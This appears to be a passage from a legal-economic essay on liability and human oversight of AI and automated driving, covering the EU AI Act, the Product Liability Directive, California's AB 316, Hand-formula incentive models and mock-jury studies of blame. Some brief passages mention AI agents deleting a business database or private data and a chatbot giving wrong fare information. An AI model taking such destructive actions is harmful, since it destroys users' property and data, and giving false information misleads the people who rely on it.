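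Giannini and Kwik recommend testing transition demands on people to make sure that users can regain control. Even if a tested transition period is long enough for 95 people in 100, the other five become liable again before they are able to drive.

Parliament could instead have kept the immunity until the user had taken control or had a reasonable opportunity to do so. That would bring British law closer to the German rule and make it somewhat less certain. But the car's driver-monitoring camera could often show whether the user had looked up when the period ended, so a court would not have to rely on the user's word.

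## Product liability and AI law beyond the traffic codes

Traffic statutes can specify who is responsible for a car at each moment, but they do not help someone injured by software in a hospital or a heating plant. In the EU, that person has to combine two general laws. The AI Act sets out what the developer and the operator must do to keep people in control, and the Product Liability Directive lets a victim claim compensation from the developer. A claim against the operator usually depends on national negligence law.

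### Who does what under the AI Act

The AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation using the system the "deployer". Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses credit or keeps a heating network safe, and safety components of products such as medical devices. For cars, the Act leaves such requirements to vehicle-approval law.

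The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behavior, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The developer can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both. A developer may therefore try to make up for a weak alarm by telling customers to put a second person on each shift.

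The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's duties. The operator must follow the instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who has to phone a manager before pressing stop lacks authority, however well trained they are. The operator must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the operator has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use.

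Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, so a nominal reviewer is not enough. He adds that a regulator can easily check whether a company assigned and trained somebody, but not whether that person would catch a real error. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, would test this better than inspecting training certificates.

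The Act also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between developers and operators, and does not adequately address design and context as causes. The experiments on clinicians suggest they are right about design and context.

### When the duties start

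These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. It moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

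Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so a developer that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A private hospital could buy a new device of an old design in 2031, and neither the hospital nor the developer would have these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

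The amending regulation also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

The AI Act does not determine who compensates a victim. Authorities can fine a developer or an operator up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of these duties, but the victim receives none of that money. A breach can still help the victim prove a claim under another law.

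### What counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026. The old rules ended before that date and the new ones had been due to start after it, which left a one-day gap that a correction in May 2026 closed.

The Directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to show that the developer was careless.

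When judging safety, a court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Under the Directive's preamble, this includes some misuse, such as a machine user losing concentration. A developer that relies on a person to watch a reliable system for hours will therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a lapse. The rule is less helpful to someone who deliberately defeats a safeguard, for example by hanging a weight on a steering wheel, because a court may well find such misuse unreasonable even though it is easy to foresee.

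The developer also remains responsible for software after the sale. Under the old rules, it could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still under the developer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. Releasing an improved version, such as one with a better alarm, does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

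#### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can recover losses under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. If an AI agent wipes someone's family photographs, that person may have a claim, but Jason Lemkin would not have had one for his business database.

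A lost job or a refused loan is not covered either, so someone wrongly rejected by an AI hiring or credit system may have to rely on discrimination, data protection or negligence law. Hiring and credit are among the main uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

#### When the operator is also at fault

Under the Directive, if a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause the harm, the developer still owes the victim full compensation. Only the fault of the victim, or of someone for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce that amount. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. Under the Directive, a carmaker found liable for a defect in such a case would owe the full amount and would have to pursue the driver for his share.

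An operator can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system without the developer's involvement and then puts it into service. A hospital might do this by retraining diagnostic software for a new disease. Choosing a setting that the developer provided probably would not count as a substantial modification.

### Evidence and presumptions

A victim rarely knows what the software detected or when it raised the alarm. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, which matters when the raw logs are very long.

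If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

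Another presumption is intended for complex technology. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that it requires a court to presume causation when technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to explain how the AI caused the harm. This description omits the condition that the victim must also show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

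This presumption will probably make more difference in some countries than in others. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to prove only that it is likely is a much lighter burden. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the change there may be small.

#### National laws and the deadline

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the existing Product Liability Act.

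Victims are worse off in a country that is late in writing the Directive into national law, because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but neither remedy is as useful as a statute that includes the new presumptions.

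### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned.

The proposal would have let courts order operators as well as developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have helped victims prove causation. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that it did. Relevant breaches included designing a system that people could not oversee effectively, and failing to monitor or suspend it. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

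The withdrawal matters most for claims against operators, since the Product Liability Directive already helps with claims against developers. It also matters for people with financial losses, whom the proposal could have helped if national law compensated such losses. The proposal would have done less for patients, because it was not meant to cover cases in which AI only gave advice and a person made the harmful decision.

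### A stop button that works too late

Suppose that in 2028 a heating company buys a new AI system to keep the pressure in a city's hot-water pipes within safe limits. The system opens a valve too far, and an alarm sounds 20 seconds before a pipe bursts. A trained employee takes 12 seconds to read the alarm, check the pressure and press the stop button. The valve then takes 15 seconds to close, so it closes 7 seconds after the pipe has burst. The escaping water scalds a pedestrian.

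The software had recorded abnormal pressure 45 seconds before the burst. An alarm at that moment would have left 18 seconds to spare. The company had also seen staff fail to stop the system in time during a drill that spring, but it kept using the system and told nobody.

| | Developer | Heating company |
|---|---|---|
| Duty under the AI Act | Make effective human oversight possible | Assign capable staff, monitor the system and suspend it if it may be dangerous |
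| Breach | Set the alarm too late for the stop button to prevent harm | Carried on after the failed drill |
| Victim's claim | Product liability, without proof of carelessness | National law, usually negligence |

The Act requires effective oversight, and a button that nobody can use in time does not provide it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The developer can point out that the button worked, and that Article 14 sets no minimum warning time, unlike UN Regulation 157, which sets ten seconds. It would have a better defence if its instructions had told the company to set the alarm at a lower pressure and the company had ignored them.

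The heating company assigned a trained employee, but it breached the Act by continuing to use the system after the drill had shown that the alarm came too late. Without the drill, it might have complied fully. The employee did nothing wrong, since she would have had to react in five seconds.

Htin argues that a law requiring people to do what they cannot reliably do makes a breach almost inevitable and turns the operator into a "liability sponge". That fairly describes a rule that requires only human presence. Under the AI Act, however, the developer in the heating case is responsible for the impossible deadline, and the company is at fault only for ignoring what it knew. Htin also recommends training staff on how systems fail. Such training revealed the problem in this case, and the company should have acted on it.

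#### The pedestrian's claim

Say the pedestrian's losses come to €300,000. She can sue the developer under the national law that implements the Product Liability Directive. If she shows that the system did not meet Article 14, the court should presume a defect, because the article is meant to reduce risks to health and safety. Scalding is a typical result of failing to control the pressure, so the court should presume causation too. The developer could still avoid liability by proving, for example, that the pipe was so corroded that it would have burst at normal pressure.

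The company's failure to act after the drill does not reduce the €300,000 that the developer owes her. The developer can then seek a contribution from the company under national law.

She could also sue the heating company. In most countries she would probably have to prove negligence, and the ignored drill would be strong evidence. In Germany a pipeline's owner is generally liable without fault, up to a limit, for injuries from escaping steam or liquid, so suing the company there may be easier than suing the developer.

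If the developer had put the same model on the market before December 2027, Article 14 would not apply, so a breach of it could not trigger the presumption. The pedestrian could still argue that a pressure-control system should sound an alarm in time for someone to act, or that opening the valve too far was an obvious malfunction.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new right to sue, so the victim still has to prove negligence, a product defect or another existing claim.

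If the pipe had burst in California, neither company could avoid liability by arguing that the software had opened the valve by itself. Either company could still argue that the pipe would have burst anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that someone else was partly to blame.

Courts might have rejected the forbidden defence even without a statute. In a 2024 case, Air Canada argued in effect that its website's chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong information about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

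A developer that cannot argue "the agent did it by itself" can still argue that the agent's actions were unforeseeable, which may bring back part of the same defence. But foreseeability at least makes useful evidence relevant, such as what the developer tested and which earlier incidents it knew about. The defence is also weaker in a strict liability claim.

Comparative fault can reduce what a defendant pays, but less than its percentage of fault suggests. In California, each party at fault can generally be made to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of the non-economic losses, such as pain. If a victim has $500,000 in each type of loss, a developer that is 20% at fault may have to pay all $500,000 of the economic losses and $100,000 of the non-economic losses.

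### Contracts and indemnities

Companies can agree in advance which of them will finally bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Suppose the heating company had agreed to indemnify the developer for any accident while its own staff were supervising the system. The developer would pay the pedestrian €300,000 and then claim it back from the heating company. A careful customer would refuse to cover accidents caused by a late alarm if only the developer can change the alarm.

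The pedestrian did not sign that contract, and it cannot limit her claim. Under the Directive, a contract cannot reduce the developer's liability even to a victim who signed it. If an agent destroyed a consumer's private data, the cap in OpenAI's terms, which is at least $100, could not limit the consumer's valid claim under these rules. Such a cap may still bind a business that the Directive does not protect.

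An indemnity also depends on the ability of the company that gives it to pay, so if the heating company is insolvent, the developer bears the loss itself. Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a company that gives an indemnity should check that its own policy covers the system.

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI models and components about the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can agree not to recover its losses from a small company that supplied defective software, but the victim can still sue either of them.

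Contracts can also provide evidence that human oversight is real. Bauer imagines a firm that sells human backup for AI work and promises to pay the client if that backup fails. If the client's loss is $v$ and the client can prove the failure with probability $\theta$, the promised payment $L$ must satisfy

$$L \geq \frac{v}{\theta}$$

for the client to be fully compensated on average. With a loss of €100,000 that the client can prove half the time, the firm would have to promise €200,000.

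A court that enforces only compensation for the actual loss would cut that sum to €100,000. English courts can enforce a larger sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer suggests that keeping people able to step in could be such an interest, but knows of no court that has accepted this.

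## Whether liability rules lead to safer designs

Damages compensate victims after a crash. The prospect of paying damages may also lead a developer or operator to prevent crashes, but only if prevention costs that party less than the damages it expects to pay.

### The Hand formula

American courts often judge care by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A party owes a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the loss:

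$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a camera that watches the driver's eyes costs $100 per car and would prevent one crash in every 5,000 cars, with an average loss of $1 million. It saves $200 per car on average, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. ($P$ here is the amount by which the camera lowers the probability of a crash.)

The formula is harder to apply when the driver could have prevented the same crash by watching the road. The camera would save nothing if drivers always watched, and the developer would have no duty to include it, but it might save far more than $200 if they never did. The developer's duty therefore depends on how drivers behave, and the experiments on vigilance suggest that developers should not assume drivers will follow the manual.

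Htin applies the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Htin thinks this is usually the developer, which can make a system understandable once instead of leaving every customer to pay for extra checking. This argument works when one party's care is enough to prevent the harm, but some safety features also depend on the user. For example, a camera that beeps at a distracted driver helps only if the driver then looks up.

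Htin also worries that the formula breaks down when a hospital buys software because it finds patterns no doctor can see. Checking the software's output by eye is then nearly impossible, so the burden is practically infinite. But the formula seems to give the right answer for the doctor, who does not owe an impossible precaution. The hospital may still owe other precautions, such as testing the software on its own patients.

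### When the developer installs the monitoring

Imagine a fleet of partly automated cars whose crashes cost $100 million a year. Better driver monitoring would cost the developer $20 million a year and halve the crashes, saving $50 million. It passes the Hand test easily. But a developer that bears only a share $s$ of the losses gains only $50s$ million, so it installs the monitoring if

$$50s \geq 20, \quad \text{or} \quad s \geq 40\%.$$

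Suppose monitoring would cost a developer $20 million and prevent $50 million in losses. If the developer bore the 33% share that the *Benavides* jury gave Tesla, adding the monitoring would save it only $16.5 million. It would leave the monitoring out, although including it would make everyone together $30 million better off.

Increasing the developer's share of the losses reduces the drivers' share. Suppose drivers could prevent a further $20 million in losses by keeping their phones out of reach, an inconvenience they value at $14 million. They would have to bear at least 70% of the losses for this to be worthwhile to them. The developer has to bear 40% to have enough reason to make the design safer, so no division of the losses can motivate both.

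A negligence rule can avoid this problem. If a court makes a developer that left out the monitoring pay for all the crashes the monitoring would have prevented, the developer faces the full $50 million. Drivers who were careless in the remaining crashes can face the full cost of those crashes. Courts must then work out which crashes each precaution would have prevented, and *Benavides* shows that this is hard even for one crash.

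Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes a more radical rule for a time when cars have no drivers. In his model, ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risk about the same as no liability would. Under his rule, damages would go to the state, so that the law could charge each of two parties the whole loss without paying the victim twice. But victims would need another source of compensation and would have less reason to bring evidence to court.

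### Buyers, punitive damages and careless drivers

Buyers may pay for safety even if the law does not make the developer pay for crashes. Let $b$ be the fraction of everyone else's savings that buyers are willing to pay for. The developer then installs the monitoring if

$$50s + 50(1-s)b \geq 20.$$

If the developer bears 33% of the losses, $b$ needs to be only about 10%. Even that may be hard to reach, because many of the savings go to pedestrians and other road users, and few buyers know how well a car monitors its driver. Some buyers dislike being monitored. If nagging alerts cost the developer $10 million a year in lost sales, and buyers pay nothing extra for safety, the developer's share of the losses has to reach 60% before monitoring pays.

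Punitive damages instead increase what a developer will spend on safety. The *Benavides* award against Tesla comes to 1.88 times the victims' losses. A developer that expected to pay that much for every crash would spend up to $94 million to prevent $50 million in losses, which is wasteful. But many victims never sue the developer. If successful claims cover only a fifth of the losses, awards of that size would cost the developer about 38% of total losses, still slightly too little to make it install the monitoring.

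Drivers might also take less care if they knew that the developer would pay. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models this moral hazard as part of a game between road users, a manufacturer and a lawmaker. In the invented fleet, making the developer pay for everything would still be worthwhile unless drivers' carelessness raised crashes by more than 60%. An increase that large seems unlikely, because drivers also risk injury, prosecution and higher premiums. The experiments suggest that drivers relax mainly because the automation has worked well, and that they probably think little about who would pay.

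### The moral crumple zone

The developer's share depends on whom people blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest person. She called this a "moral crumple zone", because a human operator with little control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish drew on case studies such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, which can show that operators are blamed in this way but not how often.

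Awad and Levine (2020) and their colleagues tested something close to this in five experiments. Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and a second was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale. When only one driver made a mistake, they mostly blamed that driver, human or not. When the first made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, they blamed the human more:

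| Experiment | People in the analysis | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short descriptions | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one pedestrian and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Imitation news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Imitation news articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

In the first experiment, a machine at the wheel was also held less responsible when a human was supposed to correct it (a score of 57) than when another machine was (68).

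The national sample most resembles a jury pool, and its gap is small. Even there, the machine scored about 66. Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers, a prediction that the national result supports only weakly. They suggest that regulators may have to set the standards, as they did in the 1960s, when carmakers had little reason to protect occupants in a crash.

People may also blame a driver who had little chance of taking over in time. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people one of five versions of a story in which a car drove itself well for a long time, then asked the driver to take over immediately, and the driver failed to do so. In some versions the driver had been watching the road, and in others choosing a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

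Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to respond, but they did not blame the driver less for it. They blamed the vehicle about 65 points less than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered as much as one who had chosen to look at the screen, and they blamed both only about ten points more than an attentive driver.

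Blaming drivers for failing to intervene can be unrealistic. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which a Level 2 system reached its limit in a bend. All 32 drivers entered the oncoming lane. A court might therefore have to conclude that a reasonable driver would also have crashed.

Other results seem to point the opposite way. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however hard the situation was. But those studies compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone, and people may blame a machine less when there is also a human to blame.

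#### When the machine cannot be liable

Software can't pay damages, so jurors who blame it have to assign that blame to another party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in cases about generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. In a case about deleted business data, one juror assigned 65% of the fault to the AI and none to its company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

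The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. That figure exaggerates the problem because it includes people who increased everyone else's share in proportion. Blame shifted disproportionately to the user or the victim in 27% of the responses that had blamed the AI.

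Three participants started from the same division of 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. With the AI removed, the first raised the company's share to 55%, the second raised it to 47% and the third lowered it to 30%. In the invented fleet, the developer would install the monitoring if it expected a juror like the first or second participant, but not if it expected one like the third.

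In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone while software limited them to six, four, two or one possible action in each emergency. After a crash, people limited to one action felt less responsible than the others. Liability is unlikely to make people more careful if they believe nothing they do will matter.

The experiments support a modest version of Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. People often blame a driver who could not have coped, but they blame companies too, and the stories participants read online leave out the engineers and documents that a trial would include. In Beckers and colleagues' study, participants who mentioned design flaws assigned more responsibility to the manufacturer. Boeing and Tesla have faced enormous costs. The moral crumple zone is easier to see in criminal law, where prosecutors charged Uber's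 safety driver but not Uber.

### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

If the law requires only that a person be present, the cheapest way to comply is to pay someone to click "approve", which does little to prevent harm. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they do harm. He argued that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies assign to them, and that their presence makes flawed software look safe, which shields the agencies and vendors that chose it. Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

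The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that lawmakers often add a person to automated systems without deciding what the person is for. They listed nine roles, including correcting errors, slowing a decision down, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and taking responsibility. These roles need different designs, because a person correcting errors needs time and information, while one slowing a decision down needs a task that can't be rushed. Htin gives the example of a judge who has to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing the software's risk score.

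Defenders of human oversight can reply that much of this evidence comes from badly designed systems. In the Swedish mammogram trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. An imperfect reviewer can also pass the Hand test if each check costs little and the errors it catches would cost a lot. Green's demand for proof in advance could delay software that is better than the people it would replace. This is a fair objection to a long approval process, but not to a short trial with some planted errors.

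Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more a person shapes a result, the fairer it is to hold them responsible for it, but the harder it is to explain how the result came about. Someone who works back and forth with the software has real influence, but an investigator may struggle to separate their contribution from the machine's. The record is simpler when a person can only press stop, but that person has little control.

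### A model of penalties and real oversight

A contract can also make a firm pay for poor oversight, as with Bauer's imagined firm that sells human backup for AI work and promises to pay if it fails. A large promised payment can show clients that the backup is real, provided courts will enforce it. Bauer's formal model of September 2026 asks when they would. It makes three main assumptions:

- If a court accepts that keeping capable people in place is a legitimate interest, it enforces the whole promised payment, which in the English version of the model is four times the client's loss. Otherwise it awards only the loss.
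- A court accepts that interest only if the payment that the market expects courts to enforce is large enough to distinguish firms with real backup from firms without it.
- The necessary payment varies between cases. It is higher when failures are hard to prove, and when the reviewer relies on the same underlying AI as the work under review, since both will tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose the market expects courts to enforce twice the loss. With Bauer's figures for England, that is enough in about 46% of cases. Courts then enforce four times the loss in those cases and only the loss itself in the rest, so the average is

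$$0.46 \times 4 + 0.54 \times 1 = 2.38.$$

This is more than people expected, so expectations rise until they reach four times the loss. If people expect only 1.5 times the loss, which is below the tipping point of 1.77, the average is about 1.03 and expectations fall to one, where no promise can show that the backup is real.

An insurance shock can push a market below that point. If insurers stop covering AI work and firms can credibly pay only 1.5 times a client's loss, courts see no promise worth protecting. If the shortage lasts long enough, expectations collapse and do not recover when insurance returns. In the model, even a modest public backstop during the shortage therefore does more good than generous cover afterwards. The United States never reaches the higher outcome, because its contract law does not recognise such an interest.

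A proof checker has verified the model's core logic, so the doubt is about its assumptions, especially the one about when courts accept the interest. Even a judge who accepted the interest would probably consider the contract in front of them rather than what similar promises achieve across the market. The figure of four comes from a dispute over default interest on a loan. Firms could also avoid the problem by writing the payment as a price adjustment, which the English rule on penalties does not cover. Bauer, who discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy, presents the model as conditional. The model concerns contracts, so it does not predict how damages for a road crash affect a carmaker.

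### Does liability for misuse deter safety features?

In a brief, the US Chamber of Commerce and its allies call the *Benavides* verdict an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed that the car needed map restrictions and a camera to monitor the driver because it had Autopilot, not that every 2019 car needed them. According to the brief, Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance. The brief adds that jurors judge old products by new standards, so a reasonable design can soon look careless in a fast-moving industry. The three-point seat belt, for example, dates from 1959 and was compulsory across the United States by 1968.

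The argument is strongest for a feature that prevents many crashes. Suppose the invented fleet would have $90 million of crashes a year with no automation and $50 million with the monitoring installed. A developer that had to pay for all the remaining crashes would get no credit for the $40 million of crashes it had prevented. If the feature earned $60 million a year before crash and monitoring costs, the developer would lose $10 million a year and might withdraw it. *Liability for Robots* makes the related point that merely encouraging the switch to safer machines could cut accident costs dramatically, and proposes a mixture of negligence and strict liability.

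That is a reason to limit liability to crashes that a better design would have prevented, not to excuse all misuse. The Florida test that the brief quotes already covers products "used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and looking away from the road in a car that steers itself is about as foreseeable as misuse can be. The seat-belt comparison doesn't help Tesla much either, because two years before the crash the NTSB had recommended restricting where Autopilot could run.

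The value of the feature that a liability rule discourages also matters. Discouraging automatic emergency braking could lead to more deaths, but much less would be lost if liability made Level 2 steering assistance more expensive or less common.

The verdict does not seem to have deterred Tesla much, since Musk's remark about allowing drivers to text came four months later. One company with an appeal pending is weak evidence, but its behavior fits neither the claim that the award would scare developers away from these features nor the hope that it would quickly make them stricter with drivers.

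### Insurance prices and promises to pay

Insurance can weaken the developer's incentive or restore it. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical fleet insures its 33% share of the losses for a flat $33 million a year. Better monitoring then saves it nothing. If the insurer cuts the premium to $16.5 million for a fleet with the monitoring, the developer has the same incentive as it would without insurance. Htin argues that insurers can apply the Hand formula in this way, but cites no premiums to show that they do. Htin also argues that insurers can spot patterns in claims that a single company would miss.

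A few signs suggest that insurers distinguish between systems. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its price per mile for Teslas while Full Self-Driving was on. The discount goes to the driver, though, so it doesn't directly reward Tesla for better monitoring. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims per mile for Waymo's driverless cars than for human-driven ones. That result is useful for pricing a Level 4 fleet but provides little evidence about cars that need supervision.

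Some carmakers promise to pay without waiting for a court ruling. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, although it had no such car on sale. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused when customers used it properly. In July 2025 BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking in China, so that owners would not have to claim on their own insurance.

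For the crashes it covers, such a promise raises the developer's share to 100%, well above the 40% at which installing the monitoring pays off for the developer in the invented fleet. The promise also costs less for a developer whose system rarely fails, so it gives buyers evidence of reliability that an advertisement cannot. But these promises cover parking, slow motorway traffic or driving without supervision, where the system does not rely on a person to catch its mistakes. They are limited in much the same way as Digital Diagnostics' coverage, which applies to one test for one disease. A Level 2 developer that promised to pay for every crash would also be paying for crashes caused by its customers' inattention. It would then have a strong reason to monitor them, but the added expense would be an equally strong reason not to make the promise.
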